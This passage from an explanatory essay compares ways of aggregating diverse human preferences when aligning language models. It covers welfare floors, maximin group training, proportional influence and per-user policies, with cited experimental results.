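The solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for people whom the floor actually protects. Other policies can tie with it under these weights, as with the earlier weight of 2.5 on Ben's utility, so the developer has to impose the floors as well. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further rise in a floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before, which is the pattern in the table.

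How much the guarantee protects people depends on the floor. A floor of zero means that nobody is worse off than with a model that chooses at random. Some policy always meets this floor, since choosing at random does. But a user whom the previous model served very well could lose almost all of that benefit and still be above zero. To protect people from losses caused by an update, a developer would set each person's floor at, or slightly below, what the previous policy gave them.

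Another version ties the permitted loss to the benefit for others. Each person has a degree of *public spirit* γ between 0 and 1, and may lose at most γ/(1 − γ) times the gain in average welfare. Nobody may lose if γ = 0, while a person with γ = 0.2 may lose up to a quarter of the average gain. This seems a reasonable way to justify a loss to the person who bears it, although somebody still has to choose γ.

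Wojtowicz and colleagues applied floors to the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers. Without floors, both the policy with the highest average and ordinary RLHF left some annotators below zero, which means they were worse off than if the choice had been random. Floors removed these losses, but the higher the floors, the more average welfare fell. A few annotators accounted for most of this drop, and leaving one of them out made everyone else better off.

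These results are calculations from estimated preferences, and nobody trained a language model to meet the floors. Estimation error may also explain some of the loss that the floors impose on other people. Annotators made about 57 comparisons each, and the fitted weights predicted about three quarters of their other choices. When the researchers randomly split each annotator's comparisons into two halves, the two estimates of how much each person's participation affects the others correlated at only 0.39. If someone's preferences look extreme by chance, a floor makes everybody else worse off to protect preferences that the person doesn't have.

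### The worst-off group

Modeling groups takes less data than modeling individuals, because people with similar preferences can share one reward model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first grouped annotators without being told who belonged together. They assigned each annotator to the reward model that best predicted that annotator's choices, refitted each reward model on its own annotators, and repeated both steps. They then trained a language model, aiming at each step to raise the expected reward of whichever group currently had the lowest, with a KL penalty for moving away from the baseline policy.

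They tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's:

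| Pair of groups | Single reward, majority | Single reward, minority | Maximin, first group | Maximin, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 55% | 56% |
| 3 | 56% | 45% | 58% | 56% |

The single-reward model served the minority worse than the original model did in all three pairs, while maximin training improved results for both groups. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any one comparison. The majority did no worse under maximin training, which suggests these groups' interests conflicted little. When interests do conflict, maximin can leave everyone else worse off, as it did Ana in the earlier example.

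A more basic problem is that comparisons only determine differences in reward, so they can't establish which group is worst off. Adding 10 to every reward in one group's model makes that group look better off without changing any of the model's predictions. A developer can avoid this problem by maximising the smallest gain that any group gets over the baseline policy. No group then loses on average, because keeping the baseline gives every group a gain of zero. The developer still has to compare the sizes of different groups' gains.

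Later work changed the objective. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Group Robust Preference Optimization (2024) minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group with a smaller loss may still be far from the best result it could get. A method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami (2026) instead maximises average welfare subject to fixed minimum levels for protected groups.

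All these methods judge a group by its average, which can hide losses inside it. Suppose Ana and Ben form one group, Cleo and Dan form another, and an update changes their utilities as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Each group's average rises from 5 to 5.5, although half of the people lose 3. If we had grouped Ben with Cleo, we would have seen the loss, because their average would have dropped from 5 to 2. Perhaps Ana and Dan like long answers and Ben and Cleo don't, but the developer grouped users by country. A promise to groups protects the people in them only to the extent that the groups match what people disagree about.

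### Influence in proportion to numbers

The methods so far guarantee people a level of utility, but a developer could guarantee them influence instead. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty always give the first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an output's probability should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality, which can be achieved by drawing one ballot at random.

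Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal these shares. If half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B first. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half the people rank B first. No method that uses only the comparisons can be exactly proportional in both cases.

The comparisons do put a ceiling on each answer's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each rival, so that share can't exceed the answer's smallest share of votes against any rival. If the model gives each answer a probability proportional to its ceiling, and the ceilings add up to S, then every answer's probability is at least 1/S of its share of first choices. In both populations above, each of the three answers has a ceiling of 50 per cent, so S is 1.5 and each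 answer gets a probability of one third. For an answer that half the people rank first, that is two thirds of its share.

For the five annotators in the earlier RLHF example, the ceilings are 60 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and zero for C. They add up to 100 per cent, so the rule is exactly proportional.

Kim and colleagues' method also starts from the set of shares that fit the comparisons. It limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, so that only a group that includes everybody can make the policy certain to choose its favourite answer. They add a parameter that gradually moves the policy from proportional influence towards the answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote, if there is one.

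Proportional influence depends only on people's first choices. Like the random ballot, an exactly proportional policy never gives a compromise that is nobody's favourite, so switching to it can leave everyone worse off.

Proportional influence also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose one person in 100 gains 200 from a change and each of the others loses 1. The change raises the sum by 101, but a random ballot adopts it only 1 per cent of the time and so achieves 1 per cent of that gain on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random ballot can lose nearly all of the achievable average welfare. They also measured the loss on real choices in four domains, giving everyone equal influence:

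| Domain | Average welfare lost, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where the typical majority was larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in an option's favour and differed over how much. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option. The random ballot lost welfare but produced the smallest differences between people when choices were nearly deterministic, though some annotators in the language-model data still ended up below zero.

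### Different answers for different users

Much of the conflict comes from giving everybody the same policy. Suppose half of the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any single policy then has an average utility of 0.5. If the model's input shows which half each user is in, it can give everyone their favourite answer, for an average of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* presents GLHF, a method that uses this freedom. The developer names some groups in advance, which may overlap. One model, trained on a single comparison per user, then answers each user according to the groups they belong to. With enough data, and if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each group's average utility is at least a fixed fraction of what the best single policy for that group would give. This is the same fraction that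 Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, which was 43 per cent in the earlier example. If a group's members share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give every time, the fraction approaches 100 per cent.

The theorem can require a lot of data to give a useful guarantee. Suppose there are six answers, six groups and a moderate limit on the distance from the baseline, and one group contains a tenth of all users. With a million comparisons, the theorem guarantees that group 43 per cent of its best average minus about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 comparisons it guarantees nothing, and even a million are too few for a group that contains one in a thousand users. Treating each person as a separate group therefore wouldn't make the bound protect individuals.

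The method did much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. One experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93 per cent of what its best single policy would have given. But serving the four coffees at random, with no training, scored 1.12. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74. Training mattered more here, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

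With a separate policy for each person, changing Ana's answers would not affect Ben's, so a developer could improve both without a trade-off. But it is hard to learn what each person wants. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide users into 1,024 types, so 100,000 users would average about 98 per type. Assuming that people's rewards share a common structure can reduce the data needed, but this helps least with people whose preferences are unusual. The developer would also have to collect and store personal information and test many more policies for safety.

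Letting users choose avoids some of these problems. If the old policy stays available alongside a few new ones, anyone who can tell which suits them can avoid a loss, and the developer doesn't have to measure utilities or sort people into groups. A portfolio could supply the new options. But the developer has to keep every option running, and users who can't judge the answers, for example because they can't spot factual errors, may choose badly.

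Menus and personal policies don't help when one decision affects several people. A donated kidney goes to one patient, a food delivery goes to one charity, and a statement written on behalf of a group can have only one wording. A personal model can also serve its user at the expense of people who never chose it, such as a restaurant owner hurt by fake reviews.
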